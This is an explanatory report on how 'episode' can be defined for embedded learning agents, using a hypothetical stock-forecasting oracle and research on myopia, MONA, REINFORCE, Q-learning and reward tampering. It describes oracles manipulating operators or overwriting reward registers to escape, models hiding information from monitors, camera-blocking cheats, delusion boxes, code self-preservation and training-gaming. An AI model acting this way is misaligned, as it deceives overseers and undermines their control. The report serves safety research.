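# Defining the current episode for an embedded learning agent

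## What does it mean for an AI to care only about the current episode?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by scoring what it does. The agent interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step, it receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase reward.

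Many tasks fall naturally into separate stretches, such as one game of chess or one conversation. Each stretch is an episode: a bounded series of steps whose rewards count together as one score. The return of an action is the sum of the rewards from that action to the end of the episode. If the episode ends at step T, an action at step t has the return

G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T).

Designers can also discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps later counts γ^k times as much. In the textbook picture, the environment resets to a starting state when an episode ends, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one went. For example, a player who loses a game of chess still starts the next one with a full set of pieces.

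An episode-bounded agent chooses its actions only for their effect on the reward of its current episode. Saying that it "cares" only about the episode describes how the agent chooses, not whether it has feelings. Safety researchers became interested in such agents largely because of a proposal for a safe question-answering machine.

### The oracle and the argument for bounding it

*Thinking inside the box*, a journal article on controlling oracle AIs, defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. An oracle's answers have consequences because people act on them, even though a system with no robot arms or bank account seems to have little scope for harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead people to release it,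 and release brings the highest reward available. Under these assumptions, the oracle chooses an output that leads to its release.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the standard reason why release from confinement would bring an agent reward. An agent that maximises reward over its whole lifetime gains from any power that lets it take over the supply of its own reward and keep people from interfering. Confinement alone does not remove that motive, but restricting which rewards the agent counts might.

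On Monday morning, the operators of a hypothetical oracle ask it which of ten listed companies' share prices will rise most by the close of trading, and it answers at once. At 17:00 a grading program compares the answer with the closing prices and writes a number between 0 and 1 to the reward register, the physical memory location from which the learning algorithm reads the reward. The operators keep a transcript of the run (one physical execution of the oracle's program on one input). Meanwhile, several copies of the oracle's program answer the same question on other machines, and on Tuesday the operators start the program again with a new question.

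For the run on Monday, the safety argument goes as follows.

1. The oracle picks its answer only for its effect on Monday's reward.
2. Escape, or influence over people, would pay off only after 17:00.
3. By then the grading program has already written the reward, and nothing later changes it.
4. So escape and influence contribute nothing to what the oracle values, and it has no reason to seek them.

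Cohen and colleagues make this argument for a theoretical agent called BoMAI. They support the claim about timing with a sealed room that opens only when the episode is over.

The oracle must give later episodes no weight at all, because even a small weight could make escape worthwhile. Suppose an answer crafted to help the oracle escape lowers Monday's reward by c, because it is a worse answer to the question, and brings a total reward of B in later episodes. If the oracle gives later episodes a weight w, it gains from the plan whenever wB is greater than c. Control over its own reward for decades could make B enormous, so a small w is poor protection. If w = 0, the oracle loses by following the plan however large B is, provided that c is above zero. If the manipulative answer scores exactly as well as the honest one, the oracle has no motive to prefer either, and the formal definition of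 BoMAI breaks such ties arbitrarily, so the oracle could still choose the manipulative answer.

The same bound matters for an oracle that can only give short answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke call it crucial that such an oracle care only about the reward for its next output, since otherwise it could split a dangerous message across several individually harmless answers. If designers trust any five-bit message but not a ten-bit one, the oracle could send a ten-bit message in two answers.

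None of this covers what the oracle might do before 17:00. In a post on what oracles might learn from their training data, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted stock-market forecast in which people buy because the oracle predicted a rise, and the price rises because they bought. Our Monday oracle could name whichever company's share price its readers are most able to push up. It could also try to talk an operator into overwriting the reward register at 16:00. Both schemes pay off within the episode, so an episode-bounded oracle has as much reason to attempt them as any other reward-maximiser. The argument therefore depends heavily on its second step, and whether that step is true depends on how fast the oracle's influence travels and how well the oracle is isolated, not on its values.

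### Later episodes and later steps

Researchers often call an agent that ignores later consequences "myopic". The word covers two different restrictions that are easy to confuse.

Suppose that at the start of an episode an agent can choose 1 point immediately, 3 points a few steps later in the same episode, or 10 points in the next episode. An agent with no bound and no discounting takes the 10. An episode-bounded agent takes the 3, because it gives full weight to later steps of this episode and zero weight to later episodes. An agent with γ = 0 at every step takes the 1. BoMAI is episode-bounded and plans ahead to the last step of its episode.

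In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind show the difference in practice. They had a language model write test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding step easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The researchers then trained with γ = 0, so that reward from the coding step could not reinforce choices made in the testing step. The resulting model earned less measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

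Writing easy tests and benefiting from them both happen within one episode, so an agent that cared only about the current episode would still have had an incentive to write them. Only the stricter, step-by-step restriction removed that incentive. However, an agent trained on immediate reward alone gets no credit for actions that help later, so Farquhar and colleagues add a second reward, in which an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later on. The agent then learns to plan ahead only in ways the overseer can recognise, and misses good strategies that the overseer does not understand.

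The two restrictions recommend the same choice for an oracle that gives one answer per episode, but they can recommend different choices if the oracle may search the web or ask a clarifying question before it answers. From here on, this report discusses the weaker restriction, which applies at the boundary of the episode.

### What training rewards and what the agent pursues

BoMAI's mathematical definition includes the sum it maximises, so there is no doubt about what it values, although the computation is far beyond any real machine. With a trained neural network, designers choose which rewards the learning algorithm uses, and the algorithm changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The designers do not directly set what the finished network aims at, so there is no such guarantee about its values.

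*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay on short-sighted agents, distinguishes myopic training, a property of the learning process, from myopic cognition, a property of the agent that the process produces. It also distinguishes "reward", which the training environment gives the agent, from "utility", which the agent is internally trying to maximise. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method. It removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but a network may still pursue multi-step schemes for other reasons, such as a character that its developers instilled.

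An oracle that cares only about the current question can be indistinguishable in training from one that cares about all its questions. Suppose designers train an oracle on historical questions whose answers are already settled, so its predictions can't change which question comes next or how it turns out. Rubi and Johannes point out that three different oracles would do well: one that tries to be accurate on each question separately, one that tries to maximise its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer, and one that tries to minimise its total inaccuracy. All three give the same answers in training. Once deployed, the oracle that maximises total accuracy gains from a rapid stream of easy questions, and the one that minimises total inaccuracy gains when people stop asking. Each could choose its answers to bring about the outcome it favours. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible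 that training yields the myopic oracle, which treats each question separately, by default, but they know of no current method that could guarantee this or check for it.

On-episode reward-seeking is the pursuit of reward for the current episode, while beyond-episode reward-seeking extends to other runs that the agent counts as itself. *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats the on-episode version as the classic case and argues that neighbouring motivations are about as plausible or more so. The unit designers call an episode, known as the intuitive episode, may also differ from the incentivized episode, which is the stretch of time over which training can reward or punish consequences.

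### The button

Telling these motivations apart requires a situation where they lead to different behaviour. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a simple one, in which an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing gives +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next.

An episode-bounded agent presses, because it counts only the +1. An agent that counts both episodes equally expects 1 − 10 = −9 from pressing, and refrains. The designers want the agent that presses, even though it does badly by any long-run measure. If it presses every time, it collects +1 in the first episode and −9 in each one after that, while an agent that never presses stays at zero. They want it because refraining means giving up reward now for more later, and a deceptive system that behaves well in training to gain its freedom afterwards makes the same trade.

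The button test has limited precision. An agent that gives the next episode a weight w presses whenever 1 − 10w > 0, or w < 0.1, so a single press is consistent with a weight of either zero or 0.05. Raising the later penalty to −1,000 would tighten the bound to 0.001, but no finite penalty would reduce it to zero. The calculation also treats each episode's choice separately and ignores any bargain the agent might strike with itself across episodes.

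One reader of the essay doubted that "episode" was the right word. It seemed very strange to this reader that an action could change the reward of a later episode, and the reader did not see the agent as the same one from one episode to the next. A reply defended the word, arguing that the example works precisely because it breaks the usual independence of episodes and so reveals a concern for the future that would otherwise stay hidden. The reply is right about the word, but the reader's doubt about whether it is the same agent is reasonable, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning settles it only by notation.

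### An agent inside its world

In the formalism of Cohen and colleagues every reward carries two labels. The reward r(i, j) belongs to step j of episode i, and each episode has m steps, numbered from 0. At step j of episode i, the agent maximises the expected value of

r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1),

given everything that has happened so far. "Everything" includes the earlier episodes. BoMAI remembers Monday on Tuesday and learns from it, so the boundary between episodes is no wall in its memory. The boundary consists entirely in which rewards enter the sum, and the index i says which those are.

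The index works because agent and world are separate in this picture. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what goes wrong when they are not, illustrates the separation with Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. His brain is not in the game, and he can treat himself as an indivisible atom. His counterpart, Emmy, is "playing real life", which makes her an embedded agent. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can change her, and it may contain other copies of her. A robot whose code and experiences are identical to another's might think of itself as deciding for both or only for itself, depending on where it draws the boundary around "yourself".

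Every real AI system is an embedded agent. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, lists assumptions under which standard reinforcement learning fully applies, including that nothing can destroy the agent or alter its sensors, and that reward arrives through an incorruptible channel. Physical machines do not meet these assumptions. Miles also claims that "no environment is truly episodic", since the real world has no reset button. As a claim about engineering, this is too strong, because a chess program can play millions of games that are independent for all practical purposes. But the claim is right in that somebody has to build the reset from parts of the same world as the agent.

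Nothing in the room with the Monday oracle bears the label i. The room contains a clock, a register, a running process and a log file. Its designers could store an episode number in memory, but that number would be one more physical thing, which the oracle could represent in its model of the world and perhaps change. "The reward of this episode" has to pick out something among these objects, and a description that fits every training run may still leave several candidates. The Monday oracle and the button bring out five points on which they can differ:

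- **What the agent values.** It could be the number in the register, or the accurate forecast that the number is supposed to measure.
- **When the episode ends.** Candidates include the moment the oracle answers, 17:00 by the clock, the writing of the reward and the shutdown of the process.
- **What a reset does.** Restarting the program on Tuesday may clear its memory and still leave Monday's effects on the market in place.
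- **Which copies count.** The parallel runs on Monday might belong to the same episode or to others, and the −10 from the button might fall on the agent that pressed it or on a successor.
- **How logs count.** Somebody may grade Monday's transcript again on Thursday and train on the result, long after the first reward was written.

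## Which stretch of time does training reward?

The operators of the Monday oracle call each day's question an episode, but the name has no effect on the learning algorithm. How far ahead training pushes the oracle to look depends on which later events can change the updates to its weights. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) therefore distinguishes two kinds of episode. The intuitive episode is the unit that designers call an episode, with reward given at its end. The incentivized episode is the stretch of time after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise.

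The incentivized episode can't be longer than training itself. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023, no update can depend on anything that an action causes more than six months later, so the episode lasts at most six months. It can be much shorter. If every update depends only on the gold coins that a model collects within ten minutes of acting, the model could ignore all later effects of its actions without doing worse in training.

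The two kinds of episode often coincide because designers tend to pick a unit after which the environment resets, and in which actions have no obvious way to affect the next unit. But this depends on the set-up, and in the oracle's case, Monday's answer can move Tuesday's market.

Language models show how easily someone could pick the wrong unit. A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) of an existing text from the tokens before it, and a number called the loss measures its error at each position. It would be natural to call each prediction an episode and conclude that training never rewards the model for looking further ahead. However, a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, stores intermediate results at each position and reads them again at later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*,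 write out what follows. Let θ(i) be the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ(j) the expected loss at position j. The gradient, which gives the direction in which training moves the weights, is the sum of

∇ℓ(j) with respect to θ(i), over all pairs with j ≥ i.

The terms with j > i adjust the computation at one position to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues compared training with and without these terms. On an artificial task that requires the model to compute values before it needs them, the loss was 0.0074 with the terms and 1.26 without them, which is no better than always answering zero. On natural text, the terms made little difference to GPT-2, a small model, but their importance grew with scale and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that models trained only to predict the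 next token can carry information about much later tokens when the task requires it. This foresight is limited because the training text is fixed, so the model can't change which tokens come later.

### One for itself or ten for tomorrow

Carlsmith gives a simple example of an agent that, like the oracle, can change what comes next. Each day the agent either takes 1 point of reward or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, which runs on the same weights after training has updated them. The designers call each day an episode. An agent that always gives earns 10 points a day from the second day onwards, while one that always takes earns 1 point a day. Training may not find the better policy, even though weights that produce giving go on to collect more reward.

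For the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, that conclusion is wrong. After each action, REINFORCE changes the policy's parameter θ by

α × (reward) × (derivative of the log-probability of the action taken),

where α is a small step size. Let p be the probability of giving, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that raising θ makes giving more likely. The derivative is then 1 − p for giving and −p for taking. Let h be the reward that today's agent inherits: 10 if yesterday's agent gave, and 0 if it took.

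| Today's action | Probability | Today's reward | Change in θ, divided by α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | p | h | h(1 − p) |
| Take | 1 − p | h + 1 | −(h + 1)p |

Weighting each change by its probability gives the average update:

p × h(1 − p) − (1 − p) × (h + 1)p = −p(1 − p).

The inherited reward h cancels out of REINFORCE's average update, which is negative whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. Training therefore pushes the agent towards taking, equally hard whether yesterday's agent gave or took. An algorithm that optimised the long-run average reward would push it towards giving. That average is (1 − p) + 10p = 1 + 9p, and its slope with respect to θ is 9p(1 − p), so the push towards giving is nine times as strong as REINFORCE's push towards taking. The updates differ only because REINFORCE treats h as a fixed starting condition, while the other algorithm treats it as a result of the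 policy.

Carlsmith accepts that policy gradients learn to take, but still suspects that training might reinforce whatever policy led the agent to start the day with 10 points, because the agent then does better than it expected. Suppose p = 0.9 and h = 10. Nine times in ten the agent gives, receives 10, and θ rises by 1 (in units of α). One time in ten it takes, receives 11, and θ falls by 9.9. Most individual updates do reinforce giving, as Carlsmith suspected, but the rare opposite update is large enough to outweigh them, so the average change in θ is 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09. Many algorithms subtract an expected reward from the actual one, which leaves this average unchanged provided that the expectation does not depend on today's action.

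The cancellation occurs only if the agent draws today's action afresh from its current policy and the algorithm gives rare actions proportionally larger updates. Even then, a single run can drift towards giving by chance. An algorithm that treats rare actions differently may not favour taking.

### Learners that cooperated anyway

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ran this kind of test on very simple agents. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by ½ and raises its next reward by 1. After cooperating, it receives 0 for cooperating again and ½ for defecting. After defecting, it receives −1 for cooperating and −½ for defecting again. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so each step was its own episode. An agent passed if it learned to defect. Plain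 REINFORCE agents almost always passed, as the derivation predicts.

Q-learning agents sometimes failed. Q-learning keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward each action brings. These agents picked an action at random 10% of the time and otherwise picked the one with the higher estimate. With the discount at zero, the estimates were averages of immediate rewards. Even so, 10 of 30 agents ended up cooperating most of the time, and the behaviour persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The researchers had given each agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set the state before its first move to "cooperate". Without such a start, every agent learned to defect.

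The agent never counts tomorrow's reward, but it can keep cooperating because it credits today's action with a benefit that yesterday's action caused. If cooperation and defection were equally common on the previous step, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so defecting would look better. But an agent that mostly repeats its last action does most of its cooperating after cooperation, where it earns 0, and most of its defecting after defection, where it earns −½. Those cases weigh more in the averages, so the advantage of defecting can disappear. In the agents that kept cooperating, the estimated values of both actions stayed around −0.07.

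In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), the economists Banchio and Mantegazza analysed a closely related effect between separate algorithms that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. They called it "spontaneous coupling". While both learners cooperate, each one's estimate of the value of cooperating reflects a cooperative opponent. Random exploration reveals that defecting yields a higher reward, so one learner starts to defect and the other soon follows. Joint defection lowers the estimate for defecting. The estimate for cooperating stays high because the learners now rarely try it, and eventually both go back to it. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this cycle disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that cooperation vanishes above a threshold exploration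 rate, and that this threshold rises with the gains from cooperating.

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) shows Q-learners moving from constant defection to a cooperative strategy. However, its simulations use a discount factor of 0.6, so the learners count future rewards and their cooperation is not evidence of a leak across an episode boundary.

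Krueger and colleagues also got cooperation without a special start, by using population-based training. This method runs many learners in parallel and, after every interval of T steps, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still used REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, but with large populations and short intervals the agents often cooperated, because selection between learners formed an outer loop around each learner's short-sighted training.

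Part of the explanation is that selection after several steps favours learners whose earlier cooperation has already raised their reward. But cooperation appeared even at T = 1, where selection looks at a single step. The researchers attribute this to the same correlation that misled the Q-learners. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so it tends to have a higher reward. They give the example of five cooperating learners, one of which switches to defection. The defector earns ½ at once, and the outer loop copies it. One step later, its own defection reduces its reward to −½, and it drops to the bottom of the ranking. When the researchers replaced the outer loop with REINFORCE applied to the summed reward of the last T steps, cooperation appeared only for T above 1, which supports their account.

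One remedy was to rotate the learners through different copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever rival arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Rotation brought cooperation close to its baseline level in most conditions, although small populations with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With rotation, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time.

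The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation, in which a system recommends news articles to users whose tastes and loyalty change in response to what they see. Population-based training produced recommenders that became accurate sooner and also changed their users faster. This simulation is the closest to the oracle's situation. If operators train twenty oracles and keep copying the ones with the best recent record, they favour any oracle whose earlier answers made the market easier to predict, even if each daily update uses only that day's reward.

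These were toy agents, some with a single parameter, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often large systems behave this way. Language models mostly learn by methods related to REINFORCE rather than by Q-learning, which is mildly reassuring. But the experiments do show that setting the discount to zero isn't always enough to make training ignore later episodes.

### What makes a learning algorithm episodic?

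Outer loops can be informal. Carlsmith points out that researchers who try several training methods and keep the one that works best are also selecting, though probably far more weakly than gradient descent. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how short-sighted training might produce far-sighted systems, makes the same point about engineers who tune training settings, but leaves open whether such tuning selects strongly enough to matter.

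Ofer, commenting on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, proposed a learning rule that has no outer loop. At the end of each episode, the rule leaves the model unchanged if it achieved that episode's goal and otherwise replaces all its parameters with random ones. Ofer argued that running this rule for long enough should produce a model that achieves its goal in every future episode, if such a model exists.

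The rule checks only the episode that has just ended, yet it selects for success in later ones. A model that succeeds with probability 0.9 each time lasts ten episodes on average, and one that succeeds with probability 0.999 lasts a thousand. Suppose that two oracles both pass on Monday, and one of them also phrases its answer so that Tuesday's question will be easy. That oracle is more likely to survive Tuesday. The rule does not protect an oracle that fails on Monday in order to help on Tuesday, so it favours influence over later episodes only when the oracle can exert it and still pass the current one, which a manipulative oracle could easily do.

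Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this rule is not episodic in the usual sense. An episodic algorithm optimises performance within an episode and treats the episode's starting conditions as fixed, whereas Ofer's rule optimises total performance and in effect ignores the boundaries. Another participant asked how anyone could tell the difference, given that the rule appears to consider only the current episode. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a policy if that policy leads to high rewards in future episodes. For Ofer's rule the answer is clearly yes, because any policy that lasts must lead to such rewards. Christiano saw no obvious mechanism for this effect in standard reinforcement learning, and said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising reward per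 episode.

Ofer later agreed that the argument does not carry over to gradient descent, but maintained that it may apply to evolutionary algorithms. Christiano asked the right question, and the derivation above answers it for REINFORCE, whose update treats the inheritance h as fixed. But "no obvious mechanism" is weak evidence on its own. The definition of Q-learning with a zero discount does not suggest that it would ever favour cooperation, yet an experiment showed that it sometimes does.

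### Actions that share a reward

Mallen, writing for Redwood Research in 2026, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, rather than as a stretch of time, the definition used so far. In language-model training, this set is often a single response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the episode ends when the model emits an end-of-text marker and a reward follows. An episode can also span several transcripts that share one reward, or cover only part of a transcript whose parts are rewarded separately.

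Shared rewards of this kind already exist. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a language model for office tasks, defines an episode as a collection of trajectories, including those of subagents, with exactly one final reward. However, the policy update is not applied directly to the subagents' trajectories. A trajectory can therefore belong to a rewarded episode without being directly trained on, and Mallen's definition needs to specify whether belonging is enough.

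Other developers extend the rewarded unit across several episodes on purpose. The LaMer method, from *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), trains a language agent on a series of attempts at a task and credits early attempts for what they contribute to later ones, so that the agent learns to explore first. *MAGE* (2026) does something similar with one discount factor inside each episode and another between episodes. Its reward for an episode is the improvement over the previous one. With two episodes and no discounting, an action in the first episode has the return

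R(1) + [R(2) − R(1)] = R(2).

The first episode's reward cancels out, and training scores the action only by how the second episode goes. *MAGE* still calls the two attempts separate episodes, so someone who relied on the name would be wrong about what the agent has an incentive to do.

Mallen's definition also allows a narrower motive. Basic policy-gradient training reinforces an action according to its return, which excludes any reward received before it. A reward-on-the-episode seeker pursues the reward for its whole episode, while a return-on-the-action seeker pursues only the return of its current action. When a single undiscounted reward arrives at the end, every action has the same return and the two agents behave identically. This is the case in much of language-model training and for the Monday oracle, which gives one answer and receives one reward.

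Seeking reward-on-the-episode and seeking return-on-the-action can lead to different choices when some rewards arrive before the end of the episode. Suppose an episode gives 4 points after the first action and offers 2 after the last. Just before the last action, the agent learns that someone is about to cancel the 4 points, and that it can prevent this by giving up 1 of the 2. An agent that counts the episode's total gives up the point, because 4 + 1 is more than 2. An agent that counts only the return of its current action keeps the 2, because that return excludes the earlier reward. Mallen regards reward-on-the-episode as ill-defined when there are several rewards, so this example has to assume that it means the total. Mallen also argues that training which rewards different actions differently tends to favour return-on-the-action seekers, because the return determines how strongly each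 action is reinforced.

The size of the set matters for safety because an agent whose reward arrives after one small task has little chance of overpowering anyone before then. Mallen considers a takeover a much more plausible route to high reward if the agent treats an entire deployment as one episode.

### Shortening the rewarded unit on purpose

MONA, the method from the earlier test-writing experiment, rewards each action separately, using its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, an agent has an incentive to control the present state and rewards but not later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control them all. An agent trained with MONA therefore still has a reason to deceive the overseer about its current action.

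One of their experiments shows how much the source of the approval matters. A language model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, for instance by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, the model did not learn to hide nationality this way, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing it.

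The researchers then stopped asking a rater whether the summary looked good. To compute approval, they instead gave the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the resulting score. The hidden signals came back. The optimiser was unchanged and still optimised only one step ahead, but the reward for that step now depended on what a later decision did with the summary, so the rewarded unit now included that decision. A designer therefore can't infer the length of the incentivized episode from the discount factor alone, because the length also depends on what the reward measures.

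Farquhar and colleagues tested horizons ranging from one step to a whole episode in a small grid world. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. With a long enough horizon, it learns to block the camera with one box and then score with both. A longer horizon made this cheating more likely but also tended to improve performance. When the horizon covers a few steps, rewards beyond it still affect the current choice indirectly, because they shape how the agent will act in the later steps within the horizon.

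*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed the contrast in this grid world, with cheating in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% under MONA with ideal approval. It then replaced the ideal approval with approval from a learned model, using small training budgets. The best version never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. So the short unit kept its safety benefit in these runs, but the agent was not much use without good foresight from the overseer.

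Another way to get long-range work from short rewarded units is to chain them. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes asking a model what it will predict at the next time step, rewarding it by that later prediction, and using the true outcome only at the last step. An oracle trained this way would not have to wait years for a grade. But if the steps were days, Tuesday's answer would set Monday's reward, so the incentivized episode for Monday's answer would last until Tuesday's answer, and Monday's oracle would gain from influencing Tuesday's answer.

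### The rewarded stretch and the agent's aims

A trained agent may come to value something other than what training reinforces. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. Similarly, a model that earns reward for coins collected within ten minutes might learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins for ever, and both aims can score equally well. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which has been selecting for only a few billion years but has produced some people who plan for the next trillion years.

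Goals without a time limit may even be easier to learn. *Non-myopia stories* imagines an AI that earns reward each day for the stamps it collects that day, and suggests that "maximise stamps" is a simpler goal than "maximise stamps until 11:59 pm". In the discussion of Ofer's rule, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, points out that reinforcement learning commonly discounts between the steps of an episode but has no discount factor between episodes. He suggests that an agent whose actions affect later episodes might naturally keep applying its per-step discount past the episode boundary.

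Another participant objected that gradient descent would shorten the agent's horizon until it stopped at the episode boundary, because looking further ahead reduces reward now. This is right only if the agent faces such trade-offs in training. In the dilemma of one point or ten, a far-sighted agent gives and loses a point, so the update pushes it towards taking. If no training episode offers a choice of that kind, looking further ahead doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so the updates don't select against it.

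Concern for later episodes can also raise today's reward. *Non-myopia stories* supposes that the stamp collector wants only blue stamps. If it cares only about today, it ignores other colours and scores badly. If it cares about the future and understands training, it collects every colour so that training won't change its preference for blue. This earns it more reward each day, so an algorithm that optimizes only for each day's reward could still reinforce its concern for the future.

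The approval that MONA relies on brings a similar risk. Carlsmith's incentivized episode covers only consequences that occur and then affect an update. If an overseer predicts the consequences and rewards the model immediately, the incentivized episode is short, but a model that plans for the distant outcome may still earn the most reward. *Non-myopia stories* describes a coding agent whose human judge scores each new feature by how many users the judge expects it to attract. The agent could learn to forecast user numbers itself and choose features accordingly. It would then be aiming at events long after it received its reward.

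## Does the agent care about the reward register or about the world the reward describes?

An oracle that pursued only Monday's reward could still surprise its operators, because "Monday's reward" can mean four different things. The first is the intended score, which is what Monday's answer deserves under the rule the operators meant to apply. That rule gives credit for forecasting the market and none for moving it. The second is the number in the reward register. The third is the number the learning update uses, normally a copy of the one in the register. The fourth is the state of the world that the score measures, which is whether the company the oracle named actually rose the most.

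On an ordinary day, all four agree. In the table below, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. "Someone" may be the oracle, an operator or an outsider.

| What happens on Monday | Intended score | Register | Update | Did the named company rise most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no interference | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Wrong answer, no interference | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Wrong answer, and someone overwrites the register | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
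| Wrong answer, and someone makes the update use 1 whatever the register holds | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Wrong answer, and someone feeds the grading program false prices | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| The oracle's readers buy the named company's shares and push it to the top | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Suppose the oracle trains for 200 days without interference. A learner that is unsure which of the four numbers it should maximise might start out thinking the market three times as likely as the register. Both hypotheses predict the same reward every day, so the odds are still three to one at the end, and more such days would not change them. Until someone interferes and the numbers differ, the choice has to depend on something other than the rewards, such as the learner's initial assumptions or the way training changes the network.

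*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes part of this problem with two reward functions. The true one represents the designer's preferences over outcomes, but the agent doesn't know it and optimises a proxy instead. The proxy in that model is a fixed function of outcomes, so an agent can exploit its mistakes but can't rewrite it, whereas the proxy in the oracle's room is a program on a disk that could be rewritten.

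### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can rewrite their own inputs. An inner environment produces an observation, which includes the reward. A program called the "delusion box" can change this observation before the agent receives it. The agent writes the program as part of its action. At first the box leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can make it output a reward of 1 whatever happens in the inner environment.

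A reinforcement learner will do so once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability that it gives to the box, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least p. Honest work is worth at most

p × r + (1 − p) × 1,

where the last term generously assumes that the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when p > 1/(2 − r). An oracle whose honest forecasts average 0.6 would switch by the time it was about 71% confident, and one that averages 0.9 by about 91%.

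The agents in this analysis are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and couldn't run on any real computer. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists, and that the inner environment can't access the box's program.

Replacing reward with some other goal does not necessarily help. In Ring and Orseau's analysis, an agent whose goal is defined on its observations uses the box to show itself observations that satisfy the goal, and an agent that values correct predictions feeds itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn nothing about the inner environment from a program it wrote itself. So an oracle that wants to *see* its forecast match the closing price has the same problem as one that wants a high number in the register.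 To want the forecast to be accurate, it needs a goal that refers to the market itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's code. In a simple case, where the agent can only be replaced by a "simpleton" program that always receives 0, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. Their learner always looks a fixed number of steps ahead of the present, so the period it has to protect never gets shorter. An oracle with a fixed deadline of 17:00 has to preserve its code and its control of the register only until then, so at 16:59 it has just one minute left to protect.

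### Tracing the routes from an answer to a score

The term "delusion box" covers several kinds of interference that need different remedies. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) separate two of them in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Reward function tampering changes the program that computes the reward, its output, or the feedback that trains it, as when an agent overwrites the register. Input tampering corrupts only the information the program receives, as when an agent feeds it false prices.

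They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, which represent an agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables as points joined by arrows of cause and effect. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. This requires a chain of arrows that runs from a decision, through the event, to a reward. If no such chain exists, the agent has no such goal. If one exists, the goal is possible but not certain, because the influence along the chain might turn out to be zero. For the Monday oracle, the chains include:

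- answer → comparison with closing prices → score
- answer → operator → grading program → score
- answer → operator → price feed → score

The operators want the oracle to work only through the comparison. Ending the episode at 17:00 does not remove the other two chains, because both can be complete by then.

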